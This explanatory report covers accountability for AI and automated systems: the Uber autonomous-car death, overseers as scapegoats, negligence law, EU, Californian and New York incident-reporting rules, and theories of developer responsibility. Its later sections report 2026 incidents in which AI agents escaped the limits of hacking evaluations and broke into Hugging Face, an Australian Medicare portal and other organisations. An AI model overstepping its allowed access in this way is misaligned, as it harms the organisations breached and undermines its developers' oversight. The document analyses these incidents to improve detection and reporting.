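| About 6 | The driver looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, and first classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency, then held off braking for one second in case it was a false alarm |
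| About 1 | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, but the system did not brake hard because it could no longer avoid the crash |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer away |

The driver had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, which gave her causal power, and a clear view, which could have given her the knowledge she needed. Her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber banned phone use while driving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

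Self-control is the disputed condition. The driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Htin likewise argues that people who only monitor a mostly reliable system disengage and look for stimulation. But phone records show that she was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Choosing to watch a show is different from losing focus after half an hour of boredom. She could have chosen otherwise, so some blame is fair.

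Uber controlled almost everything else. Whenever its software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored where she had been, which made her path much harder to predict. The software could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its drivers sometimes encountered people doing so. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

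Uber also supervised its safety drivers poorly. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of drivers in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports. A camera filmed each driver, but managers rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, so it can't plausibly claim that her behaviour was unimaginable.

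The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death. But several people at Uber could have prevented it too, and neither they nor the company faced criminal charges.

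After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It seems the company could have done all of this earlier.

### Does naming an overseer supply a scapegoat?

The objection is that requiring a named overseer protects organisations more than the public, because it gives every organisation a person to blame. The overseer's name is on the form, and after an accident the press and the courts look first at whoever was closest to it. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. An organisation can also show that it followed the rule, so it has less reason to fix the system.

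This risk is serious. The cases show that it is real but not how common it is, since Elish chose them to illustrate the problem. Leaving the overseer role empty wouldn't prevent it. The Three Mile Island operators and the Air France pilots took the blame because they were at the controls, whether or not anyone had called them overseers.

An overseer's duties should match her authority. Uber's driver could fairly answer for watching the road. She had no say over the braking delay, the Volvo's disabled safety system or the lack of a second driver, so somebody else should have answered for those. Writing down the limits of a duty in advance also protects the overseer, because she can later point to what her employer never gave her.

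The organisation should therefore also name a senior officer with the power to change the design, the staffing or the schedule. A title alone achieves little. Uber's head of operations had a safety manager's duties, but the company had no safety division or formal safety plan. A senior officer needs the four conditions as much as a driver does, and usually lacks epistemic access without regular reports.

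The organisation must also remain answerable. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that human oversight is a control, a measure for stopping or overriding a system, and that putting someone in charge of a control does not transfer accountability to them. Under European and Indian data protection law, accountability stays with the organisation that decides how to use the data. If the lender's reviewer approves unfair freezes without properly checking them, the lender answers for them, and her approvals are evidence that it designed the review badly. Darapaneni and colleagues offer this as their own proposition, since they know of no court that has divided responsibility between an AI agent's owner and its reviewer.

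They are right that accountability doesn't transfer, but it can be shared. A radiologist who had time, authority and a clear view but signed a report without opening the scan has done something wrong, whatever the hospital also owes the patient. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this, because an overseer and a deployer can both meet the conditions for responsibility for the same risk. Whether an approval is evidence against the reviewer or the organisation depends on whether the reviewer had what she needed.

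### Laws that ask for the impossible

Htin takes the scapegoat objection into the law of negligence. American courts often decide whether someone was careless with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they skipped a precaution whose burden *B* was less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a second look at each scan costs $5 of a radiologist's time and prevents one $500,000 injury in every 5,000 scans. The second look saves an expected $100 in injury costs per scan, so skipping it would be negligent.

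Htin argues that the formula breaks down when the law expects humans to make checks they cannot make. If nobody can see the pattern that the AI found, the burden of verifying it is effectively infinite. Then either nobody counts as negligent, or judges infer carelessness from the injury itself. A regulator that mandates such checks in effect mandates a breach of duty, because users are in the wrong just by operating the system. The human reviewer becomes what Htin and others call a "liability sponge".

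The warning about hindsight is convincing, but the formula can handle impossible checks better than Htin suggests because it applies to one precaution at a time. The hospital could have tested the tool on old scans with known diagnoses, bought one whose findings doctors can confirm, or gone without one. A court can weigh the finite burden of each option against the harm it would have prevented. Negligence law also requires reasonable care rather than success, so a reviewer who did everything a competent person could has not breached her duty just because she missed something. The distortion comes from examining only the reviewer, which is more likely when the law requires human review and nothing else.

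Htin proposes spelling out what reasonable care requires of the organisations involved. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities, and it would have to train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both developers and deployers would have to keep monitoring the systems and report failures. The deployer's duty is the most valuable to the overseer, because her employer would then owe her the first three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

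### Senior managers in Britain and accountable officials in Australia

Britain's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms, which began with banks in 2016, requires a written statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. This test works well against managers who never look at the results, because finding out what is going on is often one of those steps.

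Regulators have applied the regime to at least one failure of an automated system, though it did not involve AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 over his supervision of the supplier that ran the move. Naming him did not spare the bank a penalty, which is some evidence against the scapegoat objection. He was also a senior executive with real authority, unlike a safety driver.

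Australia's policy on the use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires agencies to designate accountable officials. These officials are responsible for implementing the policy across the agency, so they don't necessarily monitor any particular system. The policy also has no equivalent of the British regulators' power to fine individuals. Designating officials makes clear whom to ask about an agency's use of AI, but an agency that did only this would still have nobody to notice a wrong output.

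There is little evidence that such schemes reduce harm. When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated its regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that, and a survey can't show how they would have behaved without the regime.

The evidence on holding front-line overseers to account is not much better. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that accountability improves people's performance and how they gather and process information, but this is a bachelor's thesis that reviews other people's work and has no data of its own. Sterz and colleagues more cautiously suggest that expecting to explain her decisions could make an overseer more attentive but also add stress, and that requiring a report for every override could discourage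 justified ones. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of the overseer's approvals as well as her overrides, which is a sensible precaution.

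## Who the law requires to monitor and report, and who noticed in 2026

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require someone to watch for harm from AI systems or report it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the two claims, because it requires deployers to put people in charge of oversight and providers (the Act's nearest term for authors) to keep monitoring a system after selling it. Many of these duties don't apply yet. In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of several outside organisations. One victim, the AI company Hugging Face, announced the break-in four days before the developer traced it to its own agents.

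### Who must oversee a high-risk system

The Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them safely. The provider can build in the oversight measures or tell the deployer which ones to add. The article mostly concerns what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access.

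Article 14 also mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest requirement, since training reduces the bias without removing it. The article does not require the provider to measure how many errors overseers catch. A warning in the manual, a clear display and a stop button might satisfy an inspector with a checklist even if overseers missed 90% of the errors. A stricter regulator could point out that the article requires a system people can oversee "effectively", but the article sets no figure for effectiveness.

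The article sets a more exact rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 16%. If the same resemblance fools both of them, the figure could be close to 40%, and the second check would add little. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

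Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons" (human beings) who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a named overseer, and a hospital could hardly comply by writing that "the department" monitors its CT tool. But the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The reviewer with 96 seconds for each borrower would have a good case that she lacked the necessary support, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

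Deployers must also monitor the system by following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products). After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

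A rule like Article 26 might have changed the history of the Therac-25. The manufacturer dismissed the Kennestone physicist's suspicion, and the FDA didn't hear of the accident that year. Under Article 26, a hospital must report a serious incident to others besides the manufacturer, but someone there still has to recognise it as one.

Two smaller duties in the same article also affect detection. Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The imaginary hospital needed about a year of figures to detect a fall in its CT tool's accuracy with much confidence, so the six-month minimum would be too short. Deployers of some systems, including those used in hiring, must also tell people that software is helping to make decisions about them. A rejected applicant would learn from this that software was involved, but not that her accent had lowered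 her score.

### What providers must do after the sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. A vendor with figures from a hundred hospitals might notice slow drift or bias against a small group within weeks, which no single hospital could do.

However, Article 72 requires the data to let the provider check that the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements, which is a narrower aim than detecting harm. The man with the ruptured spleen, whose scan waited because the CT tool had filled the queue with false alarms, would probably not appear in that data. The article also sets no thresholds or schedules. Each provider writes its own monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

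*Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. It drops to 10 days for a death, and to 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, before the deadline. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

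The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL redesigned part of the Therac-25 based on a suspected cause it could not confirm. Article 73 would not have prevented the wrong diagnosis, but an authority would have had the Hamilton report when the next one came in from Yakima. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting system as an early warning that lets authorities identify harmful patterns across incidents. The FDA already had the same role in 1985, when manufacturers had to report serious injuries to it, but hospitals did not have to report, and nobody linked the Therac-25 accidents that year.

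The CT tool is a medical device, and for AI systems of that kind Article 73 covers only breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights. A missed bleed would therefore fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices. If the tool kept missing bleeds in elderly women, the vendor might have to report that under Article 73 as possible discrimination. The vendor has to know which form to use, and a pattern that is partly medical and partly discriminatory could be split between two sets of records.

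The bigger weakness is that the deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider that monitors carefully will learn of more incidents, and so have to report more, than one that barely monitors. Article 72 is supposed to prevent this by making monitoring compulsory. An authority that receives no reports from a provider should therefore ask to see its monitoring plan before concluding that the system is safe.

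### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that assess systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring software, moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

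The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. But they concern high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It's hard to see how an authority could enforce either article before those rules apply.

Systems already in use have much longer to comply. If a company puts a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if somebody later changes its design significantly. A private employer could run an old system for years without having to assign an overseer under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Giving old systems more time seems backwards for detecting harm, because they are more likely than new ones to be used with people and equipment that differ from their training data.

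### General-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for these models. A Code of Practice from the European Commission (2025) sets deadlines, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. A company can comply with the Act in another way, but it would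 have to explain why its own deadline was short enough.

The Code also requires developers to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report incidents to them. Its drafters evidently did not expect developers to find every incident in their own logs.

It is less clear whether these duties cover an unreleased model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But *Recital 115*, in the Act's preamble, calls for reports when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle. According to the European Commission (2024), the exemption for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic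 risk. The most likely reading is that a company must report an accident that happens during later tests of a model it has already released. If the company has never released the model, a lawyer could argue either side. This gap is serious because a developer may first learn what a model can do by testing it, before the safeguards for release are in place.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that amendments brought the New York law closer to California's. Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and let members of the public report them too.

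The California definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says that loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as also covering major property damage, but the statute's wording supports the law firm's reading. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also count if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a company's servers and read its files without hurting anyone, the incident might not meet any of these criteria.

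The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Because of that last item, there is little doubt that internal use can produce a reportable incident in California, whereas this is less clear in the EU. The developer must also send the office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are due every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

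New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to its Department of Financial Services. A new office there will have power to make further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly could therefore take longer to report than California allows.

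| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
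| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Discovery |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determination that an incident occurred |

Neither state does much to require outside checks on a company's monitoring. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, and its transparency reports must explain the role of any outside evaluators. This is weaker than the requirement to include independent assessments that Brookings describes. A developer that used no evaluators would have to disclose that, which customers might dislike, but nobody would have audited it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that New York's attorney general can enforce the state's law, but people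 harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that other people share. AI agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that its own agents were probably responsible. According to METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, the agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

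On 18 June, an agent entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

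| System entered | When | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September |
| Three organisations, in Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear |

The table is a poor sample for comparing ways of detecting harm because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and an incident that a developer stopped in its first minute would be less likely to make the news. But it shows that a developer's monitoring can fail to identify its own agents for a week after an attack has ended. The Medicare case shows that a government can go nearly three months without knowing that an agent entered its system.

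### What the duties would have changed

Articles 14 and 26 would not have helped Hugging Face even without the delay, because they cover high-risk uses such as hiring, and a developer's test of hacking ability isn't one of them. The organisation that ran the agents had also built them, so there was no separate deployer to notice a problem and report it.

The Code of Practice fits this case better, at least if the agents used models that OpenAI had already released. An attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI became aware of its probable involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The Code also covers cases where the developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", so OpenAI could not have waited for certainty. Under the New York governor's wording, a company might argue that a probable link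 is not yet a determination. If OpenAI accepted that the link was enough, and that the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, the RAISE Act would have required a report by 23 July. California's law would have required one by 4 August, again only if the attack met its definition.

These dates all fall after Hugging Face's own announcement, so a report would not have warned the victim, but it could have helped others. If a regulator had known on 25 July that a developer's agents had escaped the limits of a test, it could have asked other developers whether theirs had too. Asking would have been useful, because Anthropic's disclosure came five days later and its evaluations went back to April.

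The Code's duty to look at outside sources might have made a difference sooner. Hugging Face's announcement was public on 16 July, and a developer running hacking tests that week had an obvious reason to compare the dates with its own logs. OpenAI took four days to make the connection. A written rule could shorten that, for instance by requiring that comparison within a day of any reported attack that looks automated.

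The Medicare case is harder to assess because it depends on when the developer knew. If it had known on 18 June, the Code's deadline for a serious breach would have passed on 23 June and California's on 3 July. If it had found out only in September, it might have met every deadline, and the Australian government would still have waited 84 days. In either case, none of these rules would have required the developer to report to Australia. Article 73 concerns incidents in EU countries, and the American laws direct reports to state agencies.

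None of the four rules even requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. The victim has to rely on the regulator to pass the news on or the developer to volunteer it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so the victim could not use such a request to get one. Confidentiality helps protect weaknesses that a report might describe and others could exploit. But the victim needs to know soonest, since it may have to close the hole, look for altered data and warn the people whose records it holds.

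Lawmakers could therefore add a duty to notify the victim, with a short deadline that starts when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect that its agent got in. This would produce some false alarms, but a false alarm about an intrusion would do little harm, perhaps taking up a few hours of a security team's time, compared with leaving a real one undiscovered for months.

A stricter rule would count the reporting deadline from when the evidence first appeared in the developer's records, whether or not anyone had read them. This fits the view that people can be responsible for what they could have known, and developers would no longer benefit from not looking. But the rule could also punish companies that keep thorough records, because an inspector would find more old evidence, so it would be fair only if companies also had a duty to keep those records.

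### Self-monitoring and outside detection

Developers have an advantage over everyone else because they know which agents they are running, hold the logs and can stop the agents. Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it, but tracing the attack to an evaluation at OpenAI required information from inside OpenAI. An outsider who notices harm may be unable to recognise its cause, as also happened with the Therac-25. But developers also have reasons not to look hard for incidents, since each one they find can bring bad publicity, a regulator's questions and a delay to the next release.

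Victims have the opposite incentives, and they examine their own systems, where the harm is. Their ability to detect an attack varies widely. Hugging Face, a technology company, disclosed the attack on it within five days of its start, but a small charity with no security staff might never notice one. Relying on victims also means that detection begins only after somebody has been harmed, or at least broken into.

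The two sources are more useful together than either is alone, partly because comparing them gives an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. If developers report *n*₁ incidents, outsiders report *n*₂, and *m* incidents appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year and outsiders report 10, with 5 on both lists. The lists contain 25 different incidents, but the estimated total is 40, so neither group reported about 15 of them. The method assumes that developers are no more likely to find an incident that outsiders also found. Spectacular attacks will probably appear on both lists while quiet ones are missed, which would make the estimate too low, though still better than none. California and New York are well placed to try this because their laws create reporting channels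 for both developers and the public, but the laws' definitions are so narrow that there may be too few reports to compare.

The EU gives outsiders more limited ways to report problems. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. Being attacked would not entitle Hugging Face to complain this way unless it had also built a product on the model concerned.

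Most auditors visit only occasionally, so they are poorly placed to catch an incident as it happens, but they can test whether the developer would catch one. An auditor could stage a harmless break-in to a practice server, without warning the monitoring team, and record how long the team took to notice. This would apply to AI developers the empirical test of oversight that Langer, Lazar and Baum recommend for hospitals. Twenty staged incidents would give a crude estimate of the team's hit rate, which paperwork cannot provide.

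The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers that such audits need. For AI systems it supervises directly, the office can demand access and explanations, order companies to keep documents, inspect their premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could owe up to €5 million a day. These powers concern AI systems rather than every test inside a laboratory, so it is doubtful that they would cover an evaluation like OpenAI's.

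An evaluator embedded beside a company's monitoring team could see an alert on the day it appears and ask why nobody had acted on it. The news agency ANI reported that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press and other outlets.

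It is an open question how independent these evaluators would be. Under the Code of Practice, an independent external evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An evaluator whom the developer pays and can dismiss would not meet that standard. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, as would giving them the right to go straight to a regulator. Without that right, an embedded evaluator who finds something alarming is in much the same position as a worried employee. The Code lists protection from retaliation as a sign of a healthy company, but only for people who have reasonable grounds for their concerns and publish them or take them to the authorities.

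METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. The reports are good evidence that outsiders with access can investigate an incident and reconstruct it in some detail. But they give little reason to think outsiders would have noticed the attack sooner, because they came out six weeks after it, when OpenAI had already identified its agents.

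American authorities have also begun to ask questions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, Axios reported, and on 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from AI companies and from people who had recently left them. The most useful fact these inquiries could establish is the date on which each company first had evidence of what its agents had done. Without it, nobody can tell whether the Australian government waited 84 days because a developer failed to notice or because the developer noticed and failed to tell the government.

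## The case for holding authors responsible

Laws that require developers to report incidents are based on the assumption that developers should answer for what their systems do once other people are using them. Many developers disagree, and the dispute is older than modern AI. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to explain why the people who build a system keep some responsibility for it after release, even when many others contributed and nobody fully understands how it works.

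### Weizenbaum and incomprehensible programs

*Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), a chapter of Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes the programmer as a creator of universes for which he alone makes the laws. Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, added that no playwright or emperor had ever commanded such obedient performers. On this view, the programmer is clearly responsible for what a program does, because he decided everything in it.

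But programmers often fail to understand the laws they have made. In an essay published a year earlier, Weizenbaum (1975) describes compulsive programmers whose disorderly systems partly collapse after any change because the pieces interact almost by chance. Careful programmers have a similar problem. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on Weizenbaum's views, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

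Weizenbaum feared that incomprehensible programs would make responsibility disappear. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his 1972 complaint that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says". He wanted people to keep many decisions away from computers, including those in law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. On this view, a person can be blamed for handing such a decision to an incomprehensible program.

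One reviewer of the book, whose text the blogger akito-fujita (2023) reposted, replied that programs are more dangerous in the hands of poor managers than of competent ones. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. The reviewer admitted that programs are hard to understand, and thought they would be safer if they could show their reasoning. Responsibility then returns to the author, because a manager cannot add this ability to a program someone else wrote.

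### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why nobody steps forward when a computer system causes harm. She took blame to require both causation and fault, and described four barriers that hide one or the other, or let people avoid answering for the harm. She and three co-authors later revisited these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

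When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for the harm it causes. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", according to *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education. Nissenbaum found it at four levels of computing. A company may have no single person who makes all the decisions about a product. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, often using other people's software. The finished system depends on other systems, and on hardware that can also fail.

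Machine learning involves even more people. One team decides what the model should predict and collects the data, another chooses a type of model, and others train many versions, pick the best by some measure and monitor it in use. Many teams also start from a model that a large company has already trained, such as the language model BERT, which is the work of many people. If the CT tool in the imaginary hospital misses bleeds in elderly women, the fault might lie in the original images or in how the developer chose between versions. Cooper and colleagues think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms, and suggest auditing each stage instead of only the finished product. This seems right, since much of the difficulty comes from poor records, and authors decide what records to keep.

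People in the software industry speak of bugs as natural hazards that nobody can help. *Opening the sources of accountability*, an essay in *First Monday*, objects that the word covers both failures where everyone knows what the program should have done, such as a memory error that a careful reviewer could spot, and failures where the world turned out to differ from the designers' model of it. The essay's author expects much more accountability for the first kind, which is avoidable.

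Machine learning has given developers a better excuse for harm, because a model that is right 94% of the time will be wrong 6% of the time even if nobody made a mistake. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with this accuracy, whose developers dismiss each missed cancer as expected. But the developers could foresee about 600 wrong answers in every 10,000 images before they sold the detector, even though they couldn't know which patients would be affected, and they decided that 94% was accurate enough to release.

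Once people have blamed the computer for a harm, they tend to stop looking for a person responsible. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in the death but intended nothing. Developers can blame mathematics in the same way. Northpointe, the maker of the COMPAS risk score, answered evidence of racial bias by pointing out that different measures of fairness conflict, and that its tool showed no bias on one of them. Those measures do conflict, but Northpointe still chose which one its tool would satisfy. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can also switch between excuses, calling a single error a bug and then, if challenged, saying that the model as a whole performs as specified.

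Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability for them in their licences. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some also make the user the scapegoat instead of the computer, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

The barriers aren't permanent. Cooper and colleagues note that many computer scientists treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault that modellers should correct, rather than an unavoidable property of statistics, and developed methods for doing so. This example is encouraging, but it mostly shows that researchers raised their expectations of one another. It is weaker evidence about whether a company answers to the people its model has wronged.

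### The Rules

At a workshop in March 2010, philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began drafting a short statement on the ethics of developing computer systems, as Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, explains. They called it "The Rules". A later paper with the same main title, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), prints version 27, which more than 50 people from nine countries had signed, including all three authors. In short, the five rules are:

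1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. Nobody's responsibility shrinks just because more people become involved. Each person is answerable for the artefact's behaviour and effects after deployment, as far as that person could reasonably foresee them.
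3. People who knowingly use an artefact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artefact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of its sociotechnical system, meaning the people, customs, laws and infrastructure around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or its sociotechnical system.

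Rule 1 covers deployers as well as authors, so it applies to both the hospital that runs the CT tool and the tool's developer. It holds them responsible only for foreseeable effects, but these still include a great deal. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the rule to quantum computers, which could one day decode messages that people now encrypt. They suggest that quantum developers are morally responsible for this situation and its effects on society. This claim is much more plausible if it means that the field owes the public an early warning and some help replacing the old encryption than if it means that a physicist deserves blame for every stolen bank record, which sounds excessive.

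Rule 2 addresses the problem of many hands. Suppose five people could each have prevented the missed bleed. The developer's failure to test the tool on common scanners is just as bad however many colleagues also failed to test it. If the five instead divided a fixed amount of responsibility equally, an employer could halve everyone's share by adding five more people to the project. People who think blame must be divided this way may be confusing it with compensation. The family has one loss to recover, so if one defendant pays more of it, the others can pay less.

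The rule limits responsibility to what "that person" could reasonably foresee, so a contractor who wrote the tool's login screen owes little for a missed bleed. Without the word "reasonably", a manager could reduce what he owed by refusing to read test reports.

A weakness of The Rules is that they make people answerable without specifying to whom. In Bovens's terms, they identify many actors but no forum. Rule 2 also does not prevent diffusion of responsibility, so somebody still has to assign the work.

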